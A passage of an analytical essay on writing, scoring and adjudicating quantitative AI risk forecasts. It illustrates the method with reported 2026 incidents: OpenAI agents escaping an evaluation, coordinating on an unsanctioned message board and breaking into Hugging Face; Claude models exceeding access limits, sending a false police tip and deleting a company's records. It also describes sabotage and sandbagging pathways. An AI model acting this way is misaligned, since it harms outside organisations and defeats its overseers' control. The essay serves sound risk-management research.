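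This goes further than the if-then rules in most company frameworks because it explains why a given score calls for a given level of protection. But the calculation is only as reliable as the risk model behind it. With a range as wide as the one for ransomware, a company could justify either strict or lax safeguards by choosing a different point in the range, so it should announce in advance whether it will use the average or the more cautious 95th percentile.

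Because the tolerance applies to probability multiplied by severity, a limit of $50 million a year would also allow a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $500 billion catastrophe. Separate limits for several sizes of harm would prevent this.

The infrastructure example has a probability and a time window, but it lacks a minimum amount of damage and doesn't make clear whether the 10% limit applies to one developer or to the whole industry. If ten developers each reached a 10% limit and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such attack in a year would be 65%.

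### Bands for risks with little data

SaferAI's method takes months of work on a few narrow scenarios. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) aims for breadth instead. Probabilistic risk assessment is a set of methods for tracing how a complex system could fail and estimating how likely each path to failure is. It became prominent during the Apollo space programme and spread to nuclear power and the chemical industry.

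In the AI version, assessors work through a long list of a system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools it can use and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they consider how the AI could cause harm, either through skill at something dangerous or by doing a useful task badly. They then write out the chain of events leading to that harm and estimate the probability of each link. For a simple chain, they multiply the chance that the system has a dangerous ability, the chance that someone misuses that ability if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm.

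Assessors record the result as a severity level and a likelihood level. The six severity levels range from marginal harm to global catastrophe and cover deaths, economic damage and other effects. Likelihood has nine levels, from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to odds below one in a trillion, and applies to a time frame that the assessors set at the start. They must also write down their evidence, assumptions and doubts.

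The likelihood bands suit rare disasters better than the official scales for intelligence reports do. The bands separate a one-in-100 risk from a one-in-a-million risk, while both count as a "remote chance" on the UK yardstick. They are too coarse for common events, since risks of 15% and 45% both fall in the top band. Wisakanto and colleagues chose broad bands to avoid false precision about events without precedent.

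Two features make the results harder to score. The framework combines each pair of bands into a single risk level from 0 to 9, which has the same drawbacks as any risk matrix, although the assessors' log keeps the original bands. When team members still disagree after discussion, the framework uses their highest well-justified estimate. This is a sensible safety precaution, but it would tend to make a set of forecasts too high, so an auditor should score each assessor's own estimate instead. At publication, the tool was an early spreadsheet in its first user tests, so it had no record of accuracy.

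### How aviation and nuclear power support their targets

Supporters of quantitative models often point to industries that already have numerical safety targets. Campos and colleagues convert the US aviation limit, less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, to one per 114,155 years of continuous flight, or about nine in a million per year. That rate falls between the UK's nuclear limits of one in 10,000 and one in a million. Because the nuclear limits concern deaths rather than aircraft failures, the comparison doesn't show which industry is stricter.

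By the rule of three, confirming from flight records alone that a new aircraft's catastrophic failure rate is below one in a billion per flight-hour would take about three billion flight-hours without such a failure. A fleet that flies ten million hours a year would need 300 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the aircraft's parts. If an aircraft has three independent backup systems, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. Laboratories can measure a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 fairly quickly.

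The calculation is valid only if the backups fail independently. If a shared fault disables all three once in a million hours, the true risk is about 1,000 times the target. Nuclear engineers face the same problem when they estimate the chance of each sequence of failures that could damage a reactor's core. Even in these industries, the figure for a rare disaster comes from a model, though one that uses measured failure rates for many components.

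According to Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors can analyse a power network by combining the failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers, but they can't break a modern AI model into components in this way. The model's behaviour may also change with further training, and it may fail in ways its designers never considered. A laboratory can measure how often an AI system breaks a rule in a particular test, but that rate may not hold in a different setting.

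In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared five mature industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance. All five combined probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. A safety goal such as "no single failure shall cause loss of life" requires a guarantee of this kind. Touzet and colleagues argue that AI needs both, but that developers can't yet give strong guarantees because they understand too little about how their models work.

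### Inputs that evidence can test

Touzet and colleagues describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output. Testing can start with the inputs. The table shows what evidence could test each part of the ransomware model.

| Part of the model | Evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per gang | Leaked gang records, security firms' data | Sources define an attempt differently |
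| Success at each step | Trials on practice networks | Real firms' defences vary |
| Share of victims who pay | Victim surveys, payment data | Sources disagree, from about 30% to over 56% |
| Recovery cost | Yearly surveys | Costs change quickly |
| Effect of AI | Trials with and without AI | Cannot cover future models |
| Total yearly loss | No separate count for this scenario | Many victims stay silent |

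The inputs to a risk model need to be defined as carefully as the disasters it forecasts. One source used by Murray and colleagues counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. If all of them came from the roughly 3,000 people in their model of the criminal market, each person would have made about 160,000 attempts. The source may have counted every phishing email or automated scan. Murray and colleagues count an attempt only when a gang tries to exploit a flaw in a particular device, so a later investigator would know what to look for.

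A success rate is fairly easy to test once researchers have defined an attempt. If the rate were 6.4%, the chance that 100 independent attempts would all fail would be about 0.1%, so 100 failures would be strong evidence that the estimate was too high for the networks in the trial. Trials that compare hackers with and without AI could also test the effect of AI, but researchers can't ethically or practically run them for every kind of attack.

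The total is harder to test, even for a crime as common as ransomware, because official statistics don't separate this type of gang, victim and method from the rest. Murray and colleagues could only check whether the total was plausible. Their model implied that the ten gangs collected about $20 million a year in ransoms. Scaled up to the whole criminal market, that came to about $600 million, compared with an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. The two figures are reasonably close, but errors in the number of gangs and the number of attempts could be offsetting each other.

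The harm added by AI is a marginal risk, so it is even harder to test. Murray and colleagues drew their baseline mostly from the two or three years before criminals widely adopted AI. Over time, changes in defences, ransom prices and policing will make that baseline less reliable.

### Numbers for harms without precedent

Analysts can base estimates of ransomware risk on years of victims, court cases and leaked records. For a disaster that has never happened, a sceptic can say that the model's inputs are only guesses. Multiplying nine guesses together looks more scientific than making one, but the result isn't necessarily more accurate. An analyst can also lower the result by adding steps, since ten steps at 80% each give only 11%, or by leaving out other routes to the same harm.

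The ransomware method is particularly weak here because it starts with existing attacks and estimates how AI changes them. If amateurs have never attacked a certain type of nuclear facility, the baseline is zero, and multiplying zero by any increase still gives zero. Someone has to invent the number of attackers and attempts. Murray and colleagues accept that wholly new kinds of threat would need a different approach. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, is meant to apply to loss of control and biological weapons as well as cyber crime, but most of its examples come from cyber crime, where the methodology has been tested most.

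A stated range shows its assumptions, so other people can correct them. Someone who thinks there are 40 gangs instead of 10 can multiply the baseline loss by four and get about $410 million. If police later find only five, the researchers can halve the baseline and publish the change. Murray and colleagues themselves argue that specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree.

The reply is convincing for ransomware but only partly so for unprecedented disasters. Consider an invented three-step estimate for a new kind of attack:

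| Step | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has the necessary ability | 10% | 50% |
| Someone misuses it during the year | 1% | 20% |
| The misuse causes a disaster | 0.1% | 10% |

The yearly risk would be one in a million if every low estimate were right and 1% if every high one were. Outcomes over the next few years couldn't show which figure was closer, and a company with a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 couldn't tell whether it had met it. Unlike a single rating or a single percentage from a survey, the table does show where research would help most. The estimates for the last step span a hundredfold range and those for the first only a fivefold one, so a study of what happens after misuse would narrow the range for the total risk much more than another capability test would.

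There is still no agreed way to carry out or use such calculations. Ziosi and colleagues divide the open problems in managing AI risk into three kinds: those where scientists lack consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where organisations fail to apply what is already agreed. The link between test scores and real harm belongs to the first kind, and better trials could help settle it. The industry's habit of setting thresholds for capabilities instead of harm fits the second. A company that has a probability estimate but keeps no dated record of it would be an example of the third, and it could fix this without new research.

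Other questions are political. Touzet and colleagues ask who should build the models, who should audit them and how to share the results. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as aviation regulators set theirs. They argue that until then, developers set a tolerance implicitly whenever they decide which safeguards are enough, and that most outsiders can't tell what it is.

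## Rewriting real entries and testing them against 2026

An organisation can write checkable entries without first building a full risk model. It has to fill in ten fields and then leave them unchanged until the timeframe ends.

| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Event | What has to happen, in terms of acts that an outsider could confirm |
| Severity threshold | The least harm that counts, and how long after the event harm still counts |
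| Window | The first and last dates on which the event can begin |
| Probability | One number to score, with a range beside it |
| Conditions | Safeguards or policies that must be in place, or "none" |
| Confidence | High, moderate or low, with the reason |
| Deciding source | The records that settle the matter, in order of priority |
| Adjudicator | Whoever rules on doubtful cases |
| Precursor events | Smaller events, each with its own probability |
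| Review date | When the author looks at the entry again, and when the adjudicator gives a final ruling |

The precursor events are ordered by severity, from frequent minor events to a rare catastrophe. If each level includes all the more severe levels, the probabilities can only fall as severity rises. Dividing a level's probability by that of the next less severe level then gives the author's estimate of how often the smaller event turns into the larger one.

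The three entries below are written as if on 1 January 2026. This backdates two of the originals, since Anthropic published its rating in February and the UK published its register in July. The probabilities are illustrative and do not come from any company or government. It is easy to invent good or bad forecasts once the outcomes are known, so the exercise tests the wording of the entries rather than anyone's foresight.

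### Anthropic's sabotage rating

Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible" and measured it by how much sabotage would raise the chance of a later catastrophe. The rewritten entry replaces that measure with something investigators could find in the company's records.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | A Claude model makes a change to Anthropic's safety research, training data or security code that its instructions did not allow, and the change stays in use for at least seven days |
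| Severity threshold | The change reverses a published safety finding or a release decision, or costs at least $10 million to put right, by the end of 2027 |
| Window | The model makes the change between 1 January and 31 December 2026 |
| Probability | 1%, range 0.1–5% (illustrative) |
| Conditions | None: tests and internal use both count, with or without safeguards |
| Confidence | Low, because monitors may miss subtle changes |
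| Deciding source | Reports by outside evaluators who have read the transcripts, then Anthropic's own reports |
| Adjudicator | An evaluator with access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff |
| Precursor events | See the ladder below |
| Review date | 30 June 2026, and within 14 days of any rung coming true; final ruling on 31 March 2028, or 30 June 2031 for the catastrophe |

| Rung | What happens | Illustrative probability |
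|---|---|---|
| Overstep | Anthropic reports that a Claude model worked around a restriction in a test or in internal use | 95% |
| Bad change | A Claude model makes a change to Anthropic's code, data or results that its instructions did not allow, and the change gets past review | 30% |
| Lasting change | Such a change affects safety research, training data or security code and stays in use for seven days | 8% |
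| Costly sabotage | The main event, including its severity threshold | 1% |
| Catastrophe | Costly sabotage is a necessary step towards harm that kills at least 1,000 people or costs at least $10 billion by the end of 2030 | 0.01% |

The author claims that about one in eight lasting changes would become costly, and that one in 100 costly cases would lead to a catastrophe. The catastrophe is the hardest outcome to judge because someone must decide whether it would have happened without the sabotage.

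In its February report, Anthropic describes eight pathways from sabotage to catastrophe, and this ladder doesn't cover them all. For example, a model could deliberately do poor safety research without ever making a forbidden change. Anthropic thought such underperformance was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard. A separate rung could therefore be a controlled comparison in which a model takes at least four times as long on safety work as on equally difficult work of another kind. Another pathway is a "persistent" unauthorised copy of a model running inside the company. Anthropic distinguishes this from copies that last "less than a few days", so an entry could set the threshold at 72 hours.

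### A cyber attack from the UK register

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the register's new entry on data infrastructure describes an attack on one or more colocation data centres, where several customers rent space for their computers. The entry's impact rating gives only an upper limit, such as up to 200 deaths. A forecast also needs a minimum, because without one, even an attack that cost £500 would count as the predicted event.

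| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | A cyber attack, by a person or an AI agent, interrupts customers' services or takes their data at one or more colocation data centres located in the UK |
| Severity threshold | At least £100 million in losses to people and organisations in the UK within 12 months of the attack |
| Window | The attack begins between 1 January 2026 and 31 December 2027 |
| Probability | 12%, range 5–25% (the single figure is illustrative; the range is the register's) |
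| Conditions | None |
| Confidence | Moderate, because past attacks are some guide but attackers' tools are changing quickly |
| Deciding source | Statements by the NCSC, then regulators' findings, then operators' and insurers' accounts |
| Adjudicator | Three people from outside the department responsible for the risk |
| Precursor events | See the ladder below |
| Review date | Every six months; final ruling on 31 March 2029 |

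| Rung | What happens | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|
| Busy year | The NCSC's annual count of significant incidents, published in 2027, is above 204 | 65% |
| Break-in | An attacker gets into a system at a UK colocation data centre | 50% |
| Disruption | The attacker interrupts customers' services or takes their data | 25% |
| Costly attack | Losses reach £100 million | 12% |
| Very costly attack | Losses reach £1 billion | 2% |
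| Catastrophe | At least 1,000 people die or losses reach £10 billion | 0.1% |

The author could add a 4% probability that the costly attack happens and that an AI agent carries out the intrusion without step-by-step human direction.

The figure of 204 comes from ThreatCluster's *UK Government Adds AI Cyber and Election Risks to National Risk Register* (2026), which gives it as the NCSC's count "by September 2025" but doesn't give a start date. The author would have to find the period in the NCSC's original and make sure the later count covers the same length of time and the same kinds of incident.

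### A loss-of-control entry

Outsiders can't read the loss-of-control scenarios that Jarvis mentioned in DSIT's unpublished AI register, so this entry is an invention from start to finish.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | AI agents go beyond their instructions or access limits, get into an outside organisation's private systems, and carry on for at least 24 hours after their developer first tries to stop them |
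| Severity threshold | At least 10 deaths or £100 million in losses worldwide within 12 months |
| Window | The break-in begins between 1 January and 31 December 2026 |
| Probability | 0.3%, range 0.03–2% (illustrative) |
| Conditions | None: tests count, and so do unreleased models |
| Confidence | Low, because no such event has happened before |
| Deciding source | Findings of an official investigation, then outside evaluators' reports, then accounts by the developer and the victim |
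| Adjudicator | A panel of three, with one member chosen by the developer, one by the victim and one by the other two members |
| Precursor events | See the ladder below |
| Review date | 30 June 2026, and within 14 days of any rung coming true; final ruling on 31 March 2028 |

| Rung | What happens | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|
| Overstep | A developer or evaluator reports that an AI agent went beyond its instructions or access limits | 95% |
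| Outside effect | Such an agent affects an organisation that had no part in the work | 60% |
| Break-in | Such agents get into an outside organisation's private systems | 25% |
| Long break-in | They keep that access for at least 24 hours | 10% |
| Failed stop | They carry on for at least 24 hours after their developer first tries to stop them | 2% |
| Costly loss of control | The main event, including its severity threshold | 0.3% |
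| Catastrophe | At least 1,000 people die or losses reach £10 billion | 0.01% |

### What happened in 2026

In July, OpenAI's models escaped an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers over several days, obtained limited private data, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 agents that used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July, 700 of which joined the attack.

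On 9 October, Anthropic reported smaller events in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In these cases, Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or an access token, or got around a web-fetching tool's limits. Anthropic judged that the known cases had "minimal real-world impact". In one of them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a Philadelphia police website a false tip about an unsolved murder. The site recorded the tip as spam, and it never reached the police.

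The loss-of-control ladder resolves as follows in early December:

| Rung | Illustrative probability | Status | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstep | 95% | Happened | 0.0025 |
| Outside effect | 60% | Happened | 0.16 |
| Break-in | 25% | Happened | 0.56 |
| Long break-in | 10% | Happened | 0.81 |
| Failed stop | 2% | Disputed | 0.0004 or 0.96 |
| Costly loss of control | 0.3% | Open | Almost 0 if it does not happen |
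| Catastrophe | 0.01% | Open | Almost 0 if it does not happen |

If the disputed rung, the failed stop, did not happen and the open rungs don't happen either, the average score is 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. If the panel rules that the failed stop did happen, the average is 0.36.

The Hugging Face break-in alone settled the first four rungs, so the ladder counts as one test rather than seven. An auditor can score it using the probability the author gave to the outcome that the highest rung reached would be the one that was. The author put a long break-in at 10% and a failed stop at 2%, which leaves 8% for a long break-in and nothing worse. If a more sceptical author had given those two rungs 1% and 0.1%, leaving 0.9%, the outcome would favour the first author by about nine to one.

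The auditor has to wait until the window closes to calculate the scores, because an event can happen on any day of the year and nobody can be sure it didn't happen until the year ends. If the auditor scored just the rungs that had resolved by December, the first author's average would be 0.38, and someone who had put 99% on everything would get a nearly perfect score.

#### Where the wording fails

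Panel members could disagree about whether the events of 5 to 8 July count as a failed stop. After OpenAI's agents caused an outage in an internal service, its security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. By 8 July the agents had internet access and a message board again. One panel member could say that OpenAI had tried to stop the agents and failed. Another could reply that the people leading the response had not understood how important the message board was, that OpenAI itself had restarted the evaluations, and that the break-in at Hugging Face came later. "After the developer orders a shutdown of the agents' runs" would be better wording. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July, so the panel would only need to check whether any agent was still active the next day.

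The severity threshold also doesn't specify whose losses count. OpenAI delayed some of its training runs because of the incident. The £100 million threshold might not be high for a company of OpenAI's size if the cost of that delay counts, but it is high if only outsiders' losses count.

The false tip alone would have been hard to judge. Staff had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and the police form was open to anyone. Anthropic says the model should not have submitted such forms, but a panel would need to see the instructions to decide whether the model had gone beyond them.

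The sabotage ladder would score well even though it leaves out harm to other organisations. The overstep happened, and none of the categories in Anthropic's October report is a change to its safety research, training data or security code. If nothing more comes to light, the ladder's average Brier score will be an excellent 0.02. But in a separate assessment, Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In one, the model deleted a company's records. The sabotage entry does not cover these incidents because its author was thinking about harm inside Anthropic. A row for "any other unauthorised action by a Claude model that costs an outsider at least $100,000" might have covered them.

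The same assessment shows why the entries describe acts and leave out motives. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude had regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. By September, after more analysis, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their behaviour reckless, and it classed both as forms of misalignment. An entry about "misaligned" break-ins could have resolved as "no" in July and "yes" in September for the same incidents.

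None of these events resolves the UK entry, which stays open until the end of 2027. But Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, which shows why the new wording mentions AI agents. The institute is part of the British government and meant no harm, so if one of its tests had shut down a data centre, officials might not have classed the shutdown as a malicious attack.

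#### Which precursors would have helped

OpenAI had warnings before July. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs the company missed or failed to act on.

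The ladder would have required a review in May, but the author would have had little reason to change the numbers. An agent reaching the internet from an environment meant to be closed is an overstep, which the author had given a 95% chance. Because an overstep was already so likely, learning that one had happened raises the chance of a long break-in only from 10% to 10.5%.

A less expected precursor is more informative. On 12 May, during a training run, an OpenAI agent left the first of the unauthorised messages to other agents. If the author had given such messages a 20% chance, and thought they would come before 60% of long break-ins, seeing them would have raised the probability of a long break-in from 10% to 30%. That precursor is easy to pick in hindsight, but an author in January could at least have avoided filling the lower rungs with near certainties.

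An entry can also forecast how often minor events happen instead of whether one happens at all, but it then has to specify the setting. Anthropic's first review found unauthorised access in six of roughly 141,000 runs, or about one in 23,500. The UK institute's tests produced unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. The tests and definitions differed, so a forecast of "the rate of unauthorised actions" could be right for one and wrong by a factor of thousands for the other.

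Minor incidents also vary in seriousness. METR (2026) plots them by how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended limits and what it did to avoid detection. A register could use similar scales to separate an agent that shortens a web address from one that erases evidence, though judging whether an agent acted "knowingly" raises the problem of motive again.

### Which source decides

Two public collections of AI incidents could be used to decide whether a risk in the register occurred. The OECD's incident monitor finds cases automatically in news coverage, while the AI Incident Database takes reports from the public and has editors check them. Both work best for events that journalists write about. The break-in at Hugging Face was bound to appear in them, but the false tip of 18 July could not have appeared that summer, because the Philadelphia police learned of it from Anthropic on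 7 October, 81 days later.

Company reports can be more thorough because staff can search the transcripts, but they can also be late. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, and the company found it only in August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. A ruling in June would have recorded no such incidents. The entries above therefore allow at least 15 months between the end of the window and the final ruling.

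A company also decides what to tell outsiders. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names an auditor can't tell whether a case in the report is also in a public database.

An auditor can estimate how many incidents are missing by comparing two databases. Suppose one has 40 incidents, another has 30, and 12 are in both. The second database contains 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, there are 100 in total. The two databases together list 58, so about 42 are missing from both. This estimate assumes that the databases collect incidents independently. Since both rely on news coverage, they tend to include the same incidents, so the real number missing is probably higher.

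Sources can disagree about when even a famous incident began. OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May. Greenblatt describes the message board that an agent set up on 8 July, because the investigation covered only that week. The Decoder puts the start of the incident at 9 July. If an entry's window had closed on 30 June, the choice of source would have determined whether the incident counted. Requiring the break-in itself to begin within the window removes most of this problem.

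Accounts of an incident can also change after publication. OpenAI (2026) added dated updates to its first disclosure in late July. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, defends such changes because a dated correction preserves what the organisations knew at the time. An adjudicator should likewise record which version of a source each ruling relies on.

### Easy definitions

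Scoring rules reward honest probabilities, but they don't stop an author from choosing easy events. If the loss-of-control ladder had included 20 more events at 99%, and all of them had happened, its average score would have improved from 0.22 to 0.06. Having a second person rate the same events and comparing the two total scores, instead of looking at one average, helps because the easy events add almost nothing to the difference.

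Narrow definitions are harder to spot because they can look like good drafting. An entry limited to released models would have excluded most of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in, which came from an internal research model. An entry limited to models with their normal safeguards would have excluded that break-in and all four of Anthropic's incidents, because they happened in tests without the protections that customers' versions have. Either restriction would have seemed sensible in January. To avoid such exclusions, the three entries above have no conditions. An author who wants the risk with safeguards on can add it as a second figure.

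This kind of gaming is harder if one person writes the event and another gives the probability, and neither knows who benefits from the result. A company could also let its critics nominate half of the events. The critics might choose alarming events that are very unlikely, but the company could still earn a good score by giving them low probabilities.

### Who could adjudicate

An adjudicator needs enough access to answer the question in the entry. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in their full account of the Hugging Face investigation that they worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They received about 1,300 transcripts and could have ruled on whether the agents coordinated. But nearly all their data covered 7 to 13 July, and their agreement excluded the extent of the security compromise and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. They could not have settled the dispute over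 whether a stop failed, because that depends on what OpenAI did on 5 July and whether agents were still active after 19 July.

METR's later agreement with Anthropic is closer to what an adjudicator needs. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's staff to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks initially and can be extended if both sides agree. The Decoder reports that METR also wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves and search training data for similar incidents. Searching training data may be the most valuable of these for the lower rungs of a ladder, because it could show how often something happens, not just that it happened once.

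Evaluators with inside access have a conflict of interest even if they take no money, and METR took none from OpenAI. They need the company's permission for their next investigation, so they could lose access if they make an unwelcome ruling. The three-person panel in the loss-of-control entry is meant to reduce this pressure. An evaluator could establish the facts, and the panel could then apply the entry's wording to them. The panel members should see that wording but not the probability, so they can't tell which ruling would help the author's score.

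A panel also needs a way to handle cases it can't decide. It could publish the score under both readings, as with the 0.22 and 0.36 above, and count how often this happens. If an author's entries regularly get two scores, the author is writing them badly.

### Sealed entries

Some entries would help attackers if published, such as one that gives a 15% chance of a successful attack through a named weakness at a named data centre. The author can publish the severity, timeframe and probability but keep the target secret, or seal the whole entry and release it later.

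To seal an entry, the author runs the text through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different string. For example, the author might publish the string on 1 January 2027 and the text two years later. Anyone can then repeat the calculation and confirm that the text has not changed. The file should include a long random code, because otherwise someone who guessed the wording could try every percentage from 0 to 100 until one produced the published string.

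A seal alone does not stop an author from preparing ten versions with different probabilities and opening only the one that proves most accurate. The author should publish a numbered list of all sealed entries and give copies to an outside custodian, who opens every one on a preset date. If an entry is still too dangerous to publish then, the custodian can extend the seal and publish the reason. For entries that must stay secret permanently, an adjudicator with security clearance can release just the probability and the outcome.

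Companies that fear bad headlines may find sealed entries easier to accept than public ones, but a court could still order a company to hand over the text. Sealing also prevents the public from being warned while there is time to act, so it suits the details of an attack better than the size of a risk.
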